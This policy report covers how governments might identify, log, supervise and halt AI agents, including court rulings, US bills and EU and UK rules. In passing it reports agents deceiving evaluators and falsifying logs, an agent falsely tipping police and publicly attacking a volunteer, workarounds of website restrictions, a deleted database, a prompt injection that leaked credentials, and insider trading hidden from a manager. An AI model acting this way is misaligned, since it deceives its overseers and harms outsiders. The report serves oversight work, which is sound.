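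In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the appeals court looked at how data moved between the user, Amazon and Perplexity (Smith, 2026). The user's own browser requests a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The hacking law punishes a person who gains entry to a computer, and the court considered the Assistant a tool, so it concluded that on these facts the user was the person entering Amazon's computers.

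The court also relied on the rule that judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, prosecutors might have been able to charge ordinary shoppers with helping Perplexity break in. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as legally and technically right.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place. The case is back in the district court. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort.

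The ruling therefore doesn't give anyone a right to send an agent. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A job site could likewise ban agents in its terms and close the shop's account if the assistant signed in, even if it couldn't accuse the assistant's maker of hacking. But the site would have to notice the agent to enforce the ban.

The ruling may also not protect every kind of agent. Comet runs on the user's computer, but some assistants run a browser on their maker's servers, which connect directly to the website. The court declined to decide what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that gave Perplexity entry to Amazon's servers. The law could therefore treat two assistants differently because of where the browser runs, even if they look identical to the shop owner.

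S. 5051 would take much of the decision away from the largest platforms, but it might not resolve a dispute like this one. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the bill has agents enter a platform through a separate "door" and doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. An agent using this official interface would have to register, meet security standards and possibly pay fees, all of which it could avoid by working in the browser unless the platform detected it. Providers would have a reason to register only if the official interface worked noticeably better, for instance if it was faster or less likely to break when the platform redesigned its pages.

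Websites may refuse agents for good reasons, such as heavy traffic and the danger of attacks, or for commercial ones. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and its evidence of harm in this case was thin. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and the one shopping-related security risk in its expert's declaration didn't involve Amazon's site. It would be reasonable to let any site refuse an agent that hides what it is, and to make only the largest sites justify refusing one that identifies itself. That would give companies a reason to have their agents identify themselves, which neither the ruling nor a blanket ban does.

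### Anonymity

People can browse job listings or ask a clinic a question without giving their names. If every agent had to give its user's legal name, people who used agents would lose that privacy. For example, an employer that advertises on a job site could learn that one of its employees was using an agent to look for work there.

An issuer could avoid this by keeping the user's name to itself and giving each website a different code for that user. The job site would recognise the shop if its assistant came back for a second account, but two job sites couldn't compare codes to track the shop across the web. A court could order the issuer to reveal the name if something went wrong.

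This protects users' privacy from websites but not from the issuer. If the issuer took part in every check, its records would show which services each user's agent had dealt with. The scheme also depends on each user having only one issuer. If the shop owner could get credentials from two issuers, the assistant could open two accounts under two codes. To prevent that, issuers would have to compare their customers, which would take away some of the privacy.

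The register in Warner's draft is less intrusive because it lists the companies that provide agents rather than their customers. But the draft also counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a programmer whose homemade assistant reorders printer paper from a large shopping platform would have to register with a federal agency to use the official interface.

### Who controls the register

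A registrar that can refuse or remove agents has power over which companies survive. The draft bars the FTC from recognising a certification body that any single agent provider or large platform owns, controls, or supplies with most of its revenue. That rule would still allow a body that got a quarter of its revenue from each of four large platforms, even though all four might prefer strict entry requirements for small competitors. A limit on the combined share of revenue from large platforms would address this better.

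Certification also costs a small provider more relative to its sales. If an assessment cost $50,000, it would add five cents per customer for a company with a million customers and $50 per customer for one with a thousand. A regulator could base fees on company size or accept a lighter assessment for agents that can only read public pages.

### Agents that don't register

Honest providers would register, but others would pass their agents off as people, and websites would have to detect those agents from their behaviour. Even a good detector wrongly flags many people when most visitors are human. Suppose a job site gets a million new accounts a year, of which 2% belong to undisclosed agents. A detector that catches 90% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 18,000 agents and 9,800 people. If the site blocked every flagged account, more than a third of the blocked accounts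 would belong to people.

The site could instead make everyone prove that they are human, but then even people who have never used an agent would lose their anonymity. A less drastic option is to set different requirements for different actions. Anyone could look at vacancies, but users would have to show who is responsible for an account before using it to write to applicants or ask for their documents. Fraudsters would face this check whether or not they used an agent.

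Laws are harder to enforce against agents from abroad. The draft doesn't restrict registration to American companies, and it doesn't explain how the FTC would investigate a foreign provider. Such a provider would still lose access to the official interfaces if it were removed from the register, though a fine might be impossible to collect. Article 50 applies to foreign companies that put their systems on the EU market, but a European authority has little power over an operator with no staff or assets in the EU.

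Even when an agent's provider is honest, a job site in Germany may not know whether to trust a credential from an issuer in Singapore. If each country accepted only its own register, a travel assistant that booked hotels in six countries would need six registrations. Governments could agree to recognise each other's issuers, but a careless issuer in one country could then vouch for agents in all of them. Each website would still need to be able to stop accepting credentials from an issuer whose agents repeatedly caused trouble.

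## How can regulators watch agents in use and stop them?

A job site that checks the assistant's credential learns who is behind it, but not what it will do later. Tests before release have the same weakness. The maker tests one model with one set of tools, but within weeks it may replace the model, the owner may add the instruction "fill the post by Friday, whatever it takes", and the job site may start asking for a phone number that the assistant doesn't have, all without needing an official's approval.

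Some dangers don't exist yet when agents are tested. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an agent that followed instructions hidden in a web page and sent its user's login details to an outside server. Testers can check how an agent responds to hidden instructions in general, but not how it responds to a particular page written after the tests.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act still relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market. Providers must update their documents afterwards, but periodic updates are generally enough. An authority's information about how an agent behaves may therefore be out of date.

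### What supervision in use would need

The table lists what an authority would need, with invented details for the shop owner's assistant.

| Need | What it contains | Who keeps it | What it would show in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | Every tool call, with its time, result and any approval | The assistant's maker | The job site's block at 10:02 and a second account at 10:06, with no question to the owner in between |
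| Inventory of running agents | Each agent's version, owner and connected accounts | The business that runs the agents, or the maker on a small shop's behalf | The assistant can still use the payroll service months after the owner last needed it |
| Incident reports | What happened, when, the suspected cause and the remedy | The maker writes them and an authority collects them | Assistants in 300 other shops have opened second accounts too |
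| Access for inspectors | Documents, logs, source code and a working copy to test | The authority, during its inquiry | Whether the maker knew about the second accounts and did nothing |
| Power to order a halt | The order, the functions it covers and proof of compliance | The authority and the maker | When the assistants stopped opening accounts, and how many did |

The AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems. Providers must build such systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties would apply to the assistant, which ranks applicants, from December 2027.

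The Act's rules on who reads the logs are less strict. Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers have no clear duty to set up complex oversight measures, even if the provider specifies them. The shop owner would have to monitor the assistant according to its instructions and suspend it if it endangered health, safety or fundamental rights. If the instructions didn't mention the log, an owner who never opened it might still comply.

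### A log the agent can't rewrite

The orchestration layer should write an agent's log and store it where the model can't access it, because agents can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

Software can also reveal later changes to a log. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of each entry and copies it into the next entry. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. The maker could still hide an edit by recalculating the hashes, so it would also have to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. This method doesn't prevent changes, and it can't show that an entry was true in the first place. To check whether it was, an investigator would have to compare the maker's log with the job site's record of the same visit.

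A complete log of the errand would hold the owner's emails, the applicants' letters and perhaps a former worker's medical details, which is a serious objection to keeping one. The maker could keep a central record with only the time, service, type of action and hash, and encrypt the texts so that an inspector could open them only after an incident. But times and services alone can reveal a lot, such as that the owner has been writing to an insolvency adviser. Some inquiries also need the texts. A rejected applicant who suspects bias can't prove it from a list of times, and may want the maker to keep the ranking for longer than six months.

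### The Stop Rogue AI Act

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*), which Gottheimer's office says was introduced on 9 September. The bill would give the standards agency NIST a year from enactment to publish national standards, guidelines and best practices for tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" that an organisation runs.

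The bill's sponsors are mainly concerned about agents that an organisation doesn't know it has, such as one that an employee started or a supplier built into its software. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would also help organisations verify who built and operates each agent, watch it in real time for data theft or hidden instructions, and cut off its access at any moment.

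The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press federal contractors to adopt them and have federal agencies apply them in their own security programmes. Gottheimer told reporters that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The comparison overstates the bill's reach, because a driver's licence is compulsory. Government purchasing could still spread the standards, since a company that sells the same assistant to a federal agency and a shop would probably build one logging system for both.

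Each inventory would also cover only one organization. It would help a hospital find the agents on its own network, but a fault that affected 300 small shops would appear as one entry in each of 300 separate lists. A regulator would need incident reports to connect those entries.

Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox support the bill. They know the subject, but they could also profit from the bill. Infoblox, which sells services for managing domain names, praises it for promoting standards built on the domain name system. The bill's one-year deadline might speed up NIST. PYMNTS reported that NIST's work on agents drew criticism early in 2026 for producing "more listening sessions".

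The bill has not become law. On 19 November, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) found little movement in Washington towards any new federal standard for AI. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU, California and New York already have laws that require some companies to report incidents, though not all of these duties apply yet.

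| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for Annex III uses) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authority |
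| EU Code of Practice, systemic-risk models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent threats, law enforcement or another suitable authority |
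| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A list close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Reporting deadlines generally run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can stay within every deadline. In the EU, the duty to report also depends on a causal link between the incident and the company's product, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider hard to establish when several firms hold the evidence.

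A Californian incident report can be brief. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), they go to legislators and the governor instead, possibly with trade secrets removed. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of a report as unclear.

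The EU's rules on following up serious incidents are also uneven. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, but no specific rule requires it to report its findings. The Code of Practice sets a higher standard for model makers on this point. The Act expressly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents with high-risk systems, for instance with a recall, but leaves the response to incidents with models to the European Commission's discretion.

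Congress may change the American duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. An outline that one of the Act's sponsors published on 19 November would instead keep state laws that give more protection than the federal law.

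### Which incidents of 2026 would have counted?

Most of these incidents would not have counted under any of the rules. The false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody and damaged nothing, so no reporting deadline applied, and 81 days passed before Anthropic told the department. For the same reason, no deadline applied when Claude got around website restrictions. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Gardhouse and Oueslati include this among their examples of agents going wrong, but it involved neither a physical injury nor a catastrophe.

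It is less clear whether anyone would have to report the deletion of PocketOS's database. A coding agent is normally not a high-risk system, so its provider would not have to report it. The model's maker might have to, if lost data counts as serious harm to property.

Mythos 5's invented identities in the AI Security Institute's test resemble the deception covered by the last item on California's list. That item applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to bring out such deception. Mythos 5 mainly deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer, so Anthropic probably had nothing to report.

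The Hugging Face attack fits better. The agents falsified records and tried to deceive the scorer in OpenAI's own evaluation, which was meant to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests would be a weak defence. But OpenAI could have argued that the conduct didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the EU, an attack on another company resembles the Code's five-day category, but it is doubtful whether its duties extend to a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) also dates the start of enforcement of the rules on models to 2 August, three weeks after the attack began.

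OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. If OpenAI had known about the breach from the first day, the disclosure would have met California's deadline but missed New York's and the Code's.

The European rules cover one harm that the American ones don't. From December 2027, if the assistant ranked applicants lower because of their ethnic origin, its maker would have to report a breach of fundamental rights, even if only one shop was affected. The maker wouldn't have to report the second account. A duty to report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission would fill much of this gap. Without requiring anyone to estimate the damage, it would have covered the Hugging Face attack and some of Claude's workarounds, but not the false tip, which went through a form open to everyone.

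### Who supervises an agent in the EU?

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also generally supervises an AI system when the same company made the system and its model.

Suppose an Irish company sells the assistant to a shop in Germany, and some of the applicants live in Poland. If the Irish company trained the model itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the assistant. If it bought access to an American company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the assistant. The Irish company could change who supervises the assistant by switching models, although the shop's owner might notice no difference.

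Which regulator is responsible also depends on the sector. If a bank used the assistant to judge borrowers, its financial supervisor would normally take over. Data protection authorities would deal with misuse of an applicant's personal data in any of these cases. The job site and the payroll service may have no role under the AI Act, since Gardhouse and colleagues note that makers of the tools an agent uses often count as neither model providers nor system providers. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already file. That would help an official in Dublin learn that colleagues in Berlin had seen the same fault.

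Inspectors have strong powers on paper. National authorities can enter business premises unannounced, demand documents and datasets, obtain source code under certain conditions, and take products apart. They can act on complaints from the public. The AI Office has similar powers over the makers of systemic-risk models, but it needs national authorities for any physical coercion. These powers go well beyond what METR had at OpenAI, where it worked by invitation.

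### Too few officials and too many records

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140. Only two of its six units, compliance and safety, enforce the rules for agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 200 people to implement the Act, 100 of them in the safety unit. Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 posts for its national body, which must also run a service desk for companies and a "sandbox" where they can test systems under supervision. METR has about 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models.

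Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to hire. Gardhouse and colleagues find that senior technical posts pay $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. METR pays research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. The AI Office can't match the salaries at AI companies, but the UK institute's salaries show that a public body can pay more than the AI Office does. The UK institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while it is unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power to test advanced models.

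Even a much larger staff couldn't read every log. If 100,000 shops each ran one errand a month and each errand took 300 tool calls, the logs would grow by 30 million entries a month. At ten seconds an entry, reading them would take about 520 people working full-time.

Regulators can find common faults by checking a random sample of logs. If the assistant opens a second account in 1% of errands, a sample of 300 errands has a 95% chance of including at least one case. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 errands, the chance falls to about 0.3%, so regulators would have to rely on incident reports or software that searches every log. A simple rule could flag any account that an agent opens within an hour of a block, without anyone reading an applicant's letter. Finding faults that nobody has thought of requires a more flexible method, probably having another AI model read the logs. METR described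 its own AI readers as often unreliable, so officials should also check some of the logs that the software passes as harmless.

### Standards that companies help to write

The EU's technical standards should tell companies what a good log or an effective stop button looks like. Authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the Act's requirements if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. In May 2026, Gardhouse and Oueslati asked the European Commission to make sure that the standards dealt explicitly with agents, including how people can oversee an agent that works alone, how it should handle personal data that it gathers continuously, and what accuracy means for open-ended tasks. They also criticised the Act for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when control of agents depends on automated logging and the detection of unusual behaviour. By October,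 only the standard on quality management had appeared, so these questions remain open.

A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. Most of its members come from industry, and companies that help write the rules have an interest in making them easy. Universities and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money or don't know that they can. The Code of Practice had independent chairs and more than a thousand participants, but critics complained that several American developers had privileged access near the end.

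Companies also know how their agents fail, and officials who wrote the standards without them might demand logs that no product could produce. Public money would help independent members take part. If the process fails, the Commission can issue binding "common specifications". How much freedom the texts leave companies may matter more than who sits on the committee. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the accuracy standard will describe ways to measure accuracy but set no minimum, and that the Code lists tools for monitoring incidents without requiring any of them. A standard with a few fixed requirements, such as a log that the agent can't edit, would be easier to enforce even if companies drafted it.

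### Ordering a halt

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The department would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to stop their systems.

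The department could issue an order after any of these incidents:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

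Only one of these depends on the amount of damage, so the bill could apply well before damage reaches the state laws' catastrophe thresholds. The order would have to be proportionate. It could suspend a single "use pattern", such as opening new accounts after a block, and leave wage payments running. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. Defying the order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. For a company at the $500 million threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the system.

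The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model, although the bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu has also publicised test incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta hacked other companies. The bill might not cover any of these incidents. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and its supporters could argue that a real company's servers are not one, but it does not define "other structured testing". Congress could resolve this by ending the exclusion once an agent reaches an outsider's system.

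Stopping an agent can also do harm. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an automatic kill switch works only if its designers can predict what should trigger it, and that a system can be rolled back only if there is a safe earlier state to restore. If the assistant stops just after making a job offer, the applicant may already have resigned from another job. A halt order should therefore require the maker to give each owner a list of unfinished commitments. This requirement would go further than the bill's duty to notify users.

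Giella reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism because AI systems don't yet take over computers in a way that nobody can stop. The AI Security Institute's experience partly supports this view, since it was slow to notice the problem in its July test but quick to end the runs once it had. However, the institute was stopping its own tests. Even with good monitoring, a government needs legal authority to stop a company's product when the company is unwilling.

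The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. In September, the Senate blocked a similar proposal by the Republican John Kennedy.

An order to one company doesn't stop copies that others run. If a developer has published a model for download, anyone with suitable hardware can keep using it, and no agency can recall the files. The software around the model can spread in the same way, as OpenClaw has. EU authorities can ask online services to restrict the interfaces through which people reach an AI system, which helps if the copy runs on a hosting company's servers. If it runs on the shop's own computer, officials would have to ask the job site, the mail provider and the payroll service to refuse it, and those services would first have to recognise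 it. For now, nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so orders to those three companies could stop most of them.

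## Is existing law enough, or do agents need rules of their own?

No US agent bill has become law, and the EU's high-risk duties will not apply to the shop owner's assistant until December 2027. For now, people harmed by the assistant must rely mostly on older laws about consumers, personal data, employment, contracts and finance. Some officials think these laws are enough. Others would extend AI laws through guidance and standards, create a legal category for agents, or license some agents and ban others. These approaches overlap. Britain's financial regulator, for example, relies on existing law that includes a licensing system.

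### General law and existing regulators

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 25 September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson would consider new powers only after product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient. Ferguson compared an agent to a tool, arguing that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. This comparison stops companies from blaming their software, but it fits some 2026 incidents badly, because nobody had told Claude to send the Philadelphia police a false tip.

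The FTC would mainly use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that possible misuse of a general tool was not enough. The FTC has since cancelled its order against Rytr. By the same reasoning, the FTC would be unlikely to bring a case against the maker of the shop owner's assistant just because the product might misdirect wages, but could do so once the product had misdirected them.

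Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan thinks this amounts to an unwritten federal standard, under which companies need logs showing who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits the software enforced. A careful company might keep such logs anyway, but no written rule requires them, and the FTC would have less evidence against a company that kept none.

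Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also wants the government to enforce existing laws against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Ferguson and Khan have disagreed sharply about how far the FTC should go, so companies could face very different enforcement under the same statute.

The US government has promoted a similar approach abroad. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios asked countries to adopt the "Carolina Principles" and to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". A White House official said the United States would also press them not to create new AI regulators. These goals largely match what the biggest AI companies want, and nearly all of those companies are American, according to *US urges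 hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026).

The G20 ministers did agree on the principles. *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), from the U.S. Department of Commerce, summarises them as calling for investment in research, easier commercialisation and "trusted technology adoption". A government could accept these principles and still pass a law on agents.

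Kratsios's point about novelty is reasonable. Fraud is already illegal whether a person or an agent writes the email, and rewriting fraud law for every technology would mostly create loopholes. But some features of agents are new. When the shop owner's assistant finds a job site by itself, it links two companies that never agreed to deal with each other, and older laws rarely specify who must warn whom.

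### What British regulators tell firms to do

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), and each applies the law it already enforces.

The competition regulator, the CMA, has given the most practical advice. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes a business responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should:

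- tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions;
- prepare and test the agent so that it respects refund and cancellation rights;
- have someone with suitable experience review its work regularly;
- correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones.

In one of the CMA's examples, an agent that handles refunds overlooks the shop's extended returns period, and the business has to change its prompts or workflow. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Comparing the agent to an employee largely settles who is responsible to the customer. It doesn't help the job applicants and job sites in the hiring example, because they are not the shop's customers.

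Applicants do have rights under data protection law. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson of the ICO, the data protection regulator, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Compliance would require the shop to have a lawful reason to use the applicants' data and to collect no more than the job requires. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more fully automated decisions than before, but people significantly affected by such a decision can still contest it and ask for human intervention.

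The financial regulator, the FCA, can go further because firms need its permission to carry out many financial activities. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Companies must work out which of these activities require authorisation, either at launch or later as the product changes. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that a company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. Six days after publishing its approach, the FCA added examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits,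 according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

The FCA had already commissioned Sheldon Mills to review AI in consumer finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". No firm asked to change the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a business. Firms tend to prefer rules they already know how to follow, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the rules protect customers.

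Mills also identifies two weaknesses. About 26% of UK adults in the review's consumer research trust general tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial advice, but few realise that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. And if many firms rely on the same few models, one fault could spread through the whole market while each firm's supervisor sees only a small problem. Mills therefore recommends reviewing which activities need authorisation, and using AI tools to help the FCA look for patterns across firms. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the authorisation review within three to six months of the July report.

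The FCA is also preparing to change some of its rules. In March it said it would consider whether payments made by agents needed new regulation, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). By October it was planning a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A consultant at the law firm Stephenson Harwood thinks even this kind of guidance will fall short and financial regulation needs "a more radical adaptation".

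The regulators need to cooperate because one product can concern all of them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cites the DRCF's example of a retail assistant that raises questions for all four. In April, the forum acknowledged that agents were outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November, the regulators sent ministers a letter, published by the DRCF (2026), about what they expect from companies that sell these agents.

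The letter, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), says that companies' contact with the regulators "has not been consistently early or open". Under a system of guidance, a regulator may not hear about a product until everyone else does. Loosemore adds that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could leave a family unable to pay its rent, and consumer law was not written for agents that deal with public services on a citizen's behalf.

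### Extending the AI Act without rewriting it

*Ahead of the Curve* (Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2025), a report from the think tank The Future Society, argues that the EU's AI Act already covers agents through its rules for models and for systems, but that the details need filling in. It groups the necessary measures under risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight, and divides the work along the supply chain. For example, a model's developer might train it to obey a stop command, the company that builds an assistant on the model would build a reliable stop function around that command, and a shop owner using the assistant would use the function as instructed.

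The European Commission can revise guidance in months, whereas amending the Act requires the agreement of Parliament and the member states. This makes guidance easier to update as the technology changes. If most agents stop using web browsers in 2028, the Commission can replace the examples in its guidance without amending the Act.

But guidance can't create a duty that the Act lacks. The Commission can explain when ranking applicants is high-risk, but it can't use guidance to make companies report forbidden second accounts. It can amend Annex III to add uses within the eight existing areas, but it can't add a ninth area for agents that make payments. Oueslati seems to have become less optimistic since 2025. Oueslati's May 2026 article with Gardhouse is titled *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, though it still asks for better standards and doesn't call for a new law.

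### A legal category for agents

A legislature could instead define AI agents and attach duties to any company that makes or runs one. The AI AGENT Act, which would require agents to be registered and loyal to their users, is the most developed American example. China's policy document on agents also treats them as a distinct category, but it has no penalties. Rules for agents as a category would cover the assistant's second account and its wage payments whether or not the assistant counted as recruitment software.

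Deciding which systems agent-specific rules should cover is difficult. Suppose a law borrowed the threshold that Staufer and colleagues used for their index and covered products that make at least three tool calls without guidance. It would cover a program that searches ten library catalogues but not one that empties a bank account in two calls. According to the law firm Wiggin, British businesses have told regulators that they would prefer duties based on what a system does and how autonomous it is to a simple division between "agentic" and "non-agentic" tools. The DRCF's foresight paper of March 2026 uses a five-level scale of autonomy, which the law firm Ashurst describes as running from "tool" to a largely theoretical "autonomous actor". A scale avoids a single cutoff, but a law with fines would need to define each level, which would create four boundaries to dispute instead of one.

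Some proposals would give agents a legal status of their own. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission never proposed it. An electronic person could pay victims only from money others had given it. If the owner put $500 in an agent's account and the agent caused $5,000 in losses, the victims would be worse off than if they could sue the owner.

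Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that some AI systems should be allowed to make contracts, own property and sue, because a system with its own goals would then have something to lose from a conflict with people. Their argument concerns future systems with independent goals, so it hardly applies to an assistant that only runs errands for a shop.

### Agents that obey the law themselves

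O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the user orders them. They think the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights. Their main worry is "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they commit crimes for the people they serve. They are especially concerned about governments, because human officials can protect the public by refusing unlawful orders, while obedient agents would carry them out. They would therefore have governments deploy agents in sensitive roles only if the agents are law-following.

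This would demand a lot of the shop owner's assistant. Before each step, it would have to work out which country's law applied, establish the relevant facts, interpret the law, and decide what to do if the answer was unclear. Some questions are easy, such as whether $9 an hour is below the local minimum wage. Others depend on information the assistant doesn't have. For example, a job requirement can be unlawful because it excludes many more women than men without a good reason, and 40 applications may be too few to reveal the pattern. Many laws also depend on what a person knew or intended, and it is unclear how to apply those laws to software.

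A law-following agent might also do things its user dislikes but a court would permit. Opening a second account breaks the job site's terms, which in many places is a breach of contract but not a crime. A developer would have to decide whether "law" includes every contract the agent accepts. If it doesn't, the agent could still ignore the site's rules, but if it does, every website could write rules that the agent must treat as law.

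Tests suggest that agents can break rules they know, so ignorance of the rules is not the main problem. In a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 worked as a stock trader in a simulated company, received an inside tip and came under pressure to perform. It often traded on the tip despite recognising that it shouldn't, then hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is far behind current models, but Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between its words and actions in the reruns of the AI Security Institute's test.

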